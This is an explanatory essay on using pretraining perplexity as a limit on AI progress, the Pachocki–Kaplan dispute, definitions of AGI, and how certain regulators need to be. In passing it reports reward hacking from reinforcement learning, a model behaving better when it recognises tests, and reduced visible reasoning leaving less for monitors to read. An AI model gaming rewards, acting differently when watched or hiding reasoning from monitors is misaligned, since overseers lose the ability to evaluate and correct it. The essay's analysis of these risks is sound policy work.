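Perplexity has several advantages for this purpose. Unlike most benchmarks, it doesn't have a ceiling that models soon reach, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. Nobody has to decide how much algebra should count relative to poetry. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

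Someone still has to choose the text on which perplexity is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI had used computer code, which developers have emphasised more in recent models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and using one instead of another didn't change his main conclusion. For these models, the choice of text seems to matter little, though it could have been an important value judgement.

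### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that developers must avoid letting AI systems build ever better AI without human oversight. He considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's own figures, but he thinks the measure would make a poor limit.

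His main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
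|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.88, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Anthropic measures loss on its own data in its own units, so we can't compare its 0.279 with OpenAI's 0.904.

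The relationship between the two measures also changes over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI made hardly any progress in that time. Then, in 2026, its pretraining loss began to fall roughly four to ten times as fast as before. According to 机器之心, METR found that progress on the ECI did not speed up as much. People who choose different measures may therefore disagree about when AI accelerated, even if they accept all the results.

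Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. He used 19 open reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, to predict ECI from perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, models improved by 6.9 ECI points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the leading open models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading closed models, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress.

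Ivanov doubts that his estimate will carry over neatly to closed models. Developers built the models he studied without a cap on perplexity, and a cap would give them more reason to improve the rest of their training. Even if his estimate is right, the size of the slowdown depends on the scale used to measure it. Under the rough rule that 5 ECI points double the time horizon, two years of progress would multiply time horizons by about 7 with the cap and about 40 without it. Halving the speed of progress in ECI points would therefore leave models after two years with about a sixth of the time horizon they would otherwise have.

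Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their models' perplexity look worse without weakening the final product, for instance by changing how they finish pretraining. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so the company would lose little. To lower its ECI, by contrast, a company would have to release a worse product or lie about its results. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how perplexity can mislead. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still have any level of capability.

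A badly designed limit could also affect companies unequally, even if none of them cheated. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a 25% chance. One treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a 50% chance, and has an average loss of 0.69 per token. Their predictions are equally good, but the second model looks better. David Manheim, who wrote the post that quotes Pachocki, says Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, for example by measuring loss per character. Manheim also thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

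Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them rewards a model can teach it to seek high scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, he reports four models' scores in an automated search for bad behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much stronger Fable 5.2, with the other two in between.

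This is fairly weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well partly because it detected the test. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer gave the same model more reinforcement learning, which a cap might encourage.

However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects better pretraining to also improve the models that do the monitoring. He thinks restricting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unlimited would be riskier.

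He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds more measures, including how well people oversee the company's AI agents. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", so the two proposals are closer than they may sound.

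Neither set of limits would stop developers from finding better training methods while they waited. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions this as another of Anthropic's concerns. A developer that spent a year below a limit might then be able to far exceed it almost at once.

A measure written into law can stop tracking what people care about. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training to identify the most advanced models. But 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better methods had let Anthropic do more with less computation. Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would cover more models now but could become outdated in the same way.

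### Facts and priorities in the perplexity dispute

Much of the argument between Pachocki and Kaplan is factual. Researchers could ask one team to make a model's perplexity look worse and another to detect the manipulation. They could train several copies of a model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and see which behave badly. They could also check whether monitors improve as fast as models' ability to hide their reasoning. Companies might be reluctant to share the results, but people with different values could accept them.

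Other questions depend on which abilities matter. Someone who mainly fears that AI will speed up its own development would want a limit based on research ability, while someone who is mainly afraid of biological attacks might care more about a much weaker model that can explain how to grow viruses. They could agree on every model's perplexity and ECI and still want to stop different models.

They might also disagree about which mistakes are worse. Stopping GPT-4.5 unnecessarily would have deprived people of a useful model, but allowing a dangerous model with the same loss as o3 could have done much more harm. Evidence can show how often each measure leads to each kind of mistake, but people must still decide how many delays to accept to prevent one disaster.

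### What counts as economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter raises similar questions because it defines AGI as machines that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Earnings are the obvious measure of economic value, but "most" could mean most of the pay, hours or workers.

Suppose a town has 55 care workers who earn $30,000 a year, 25 office workers who earn $60,000 and 20 programmers who earn $150,000. A machine outperforms the office workers and programmers but can't do care work. Those two groups earn 73% of the town's pay but make up only 45% of its workers. If AGI means a machine that outperforms people at most work, this machine qualifies when work is measured by pay but not when it is measured by number of workers.

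Weighting by pay leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after your own children or an elderly parent. If two neighbours paid each other to mind their children, the same work would count. Pay also depends on how many people can do a job and how much bargaining power they have, so it is a poor guide to how much intelligence the job takes or how much the job matters.

The machine could also change the weights. Suppose it becomes so cheap that people will pay a programmer only $20,000 and an office worker only $30,000. The work it can do then accounts for 41% of the town's pay instead of 73%. It would no longer count as AGI, although its abilities would be the same. OpenAI could avoid this by using the wages of a fixed year, but someone would have to choose the year.

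The best defence of the economic definition is that it helps predict what AI will do to jobs, wages and tax revenue. A finance minister who needs such a forecast has good reason to weight tasks by pay, whether or not she thinks programmers do more valuable work than carers. Researchers could then compare weightings by how accurately they predict these effects. Lewis similarly defends economic measures by arguing that we may not know what an ECI of 300 would mean, but we already know why we should care if unemployment doubles.

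Economic measures avoid some of the problems with capability scores, but the two may be only loosely related. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies found that effects on software engineers' productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. Companies have to reorganise their work before they can benefit much from a new model. A machine could therefore meet OpenAI's definition years before the economy changed greatly. Even a perfect economic forecast would be of little use in judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

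### When a contract depended on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and received rights to use its technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's board could decide when the company had achieved AGI, even though OpenAI would gain from declaring that it had.

The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed the year before on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to verify than intelligence, which is a sensible consideration in a contract. But a company might earn that much from a narrow product with no competitors, or earn far less from a highly intelligent system that its rivals could copy.

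In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified one. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last until 2032. Neither date depends on AGI, so the companies no longer needed to agree on what general intelligence is. They still hadn't agreed when OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era later that year, but the declaration didn't affect either date.

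### How certain people need to be

A regulator can't always replace a difficult judgement with a date. If a new model might be dangerous, someone has to decide how much evidence would justify stopping it. That decision carries what philosophers call *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because people could die if we were wrong about the drug.

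We can apply this to a new AI model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Stopping it is the better choice if

*p* × harm from releasing a dangerous model > (1 − *p*) × cost of stopping a safe one

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should stop the model when *p* is above 50%. If releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Two officials who both put the danger at 5% could therefore reach opposite decisions without disagreeing about the model.

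Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to make such decisions. They can report the probability and let officials decide what to do. This is good advice when scientists can follow it, because it would keep many disagreements about values out of their results. But they also have to make smaller decisions before they can calculate a probability. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, gave the example of researchers who studied whether a chemical caused tumours in rats and had to classify borderline samples. People who test AI models face similar decisions when a conversation might show either deception or confusion. If they count every unclear case as deception, they will miss fewer dangerous models but raise more false alarms.

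The right threshold also depends on the decision being made. A safety regulator might order extra tests if there was a 5% chance that a system could do most research without people. A minister deciding whether to close a training programme for human researchers should want to be much more certain. The regulator could therefore act as if AGI had arrived while the minister did not, even if they used the same definition of AGI and the same evidence.

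Using several measures, as Pachocki and Kaplan both suggest, doesn't remove this choice. Suppose a regulator has three tests, each of which misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the tests make their mistakes independently. If the regulator stops any model that fails at least one test, it will miss about 3% of dangerous models but stop 27% of safe ones. If it stops only models that fail all three, it will stop 0.1% of safe models but miss 66% of dangerous ones. Real tests often make the same mistakes, so combining them would probably change the error rates less than in this example.
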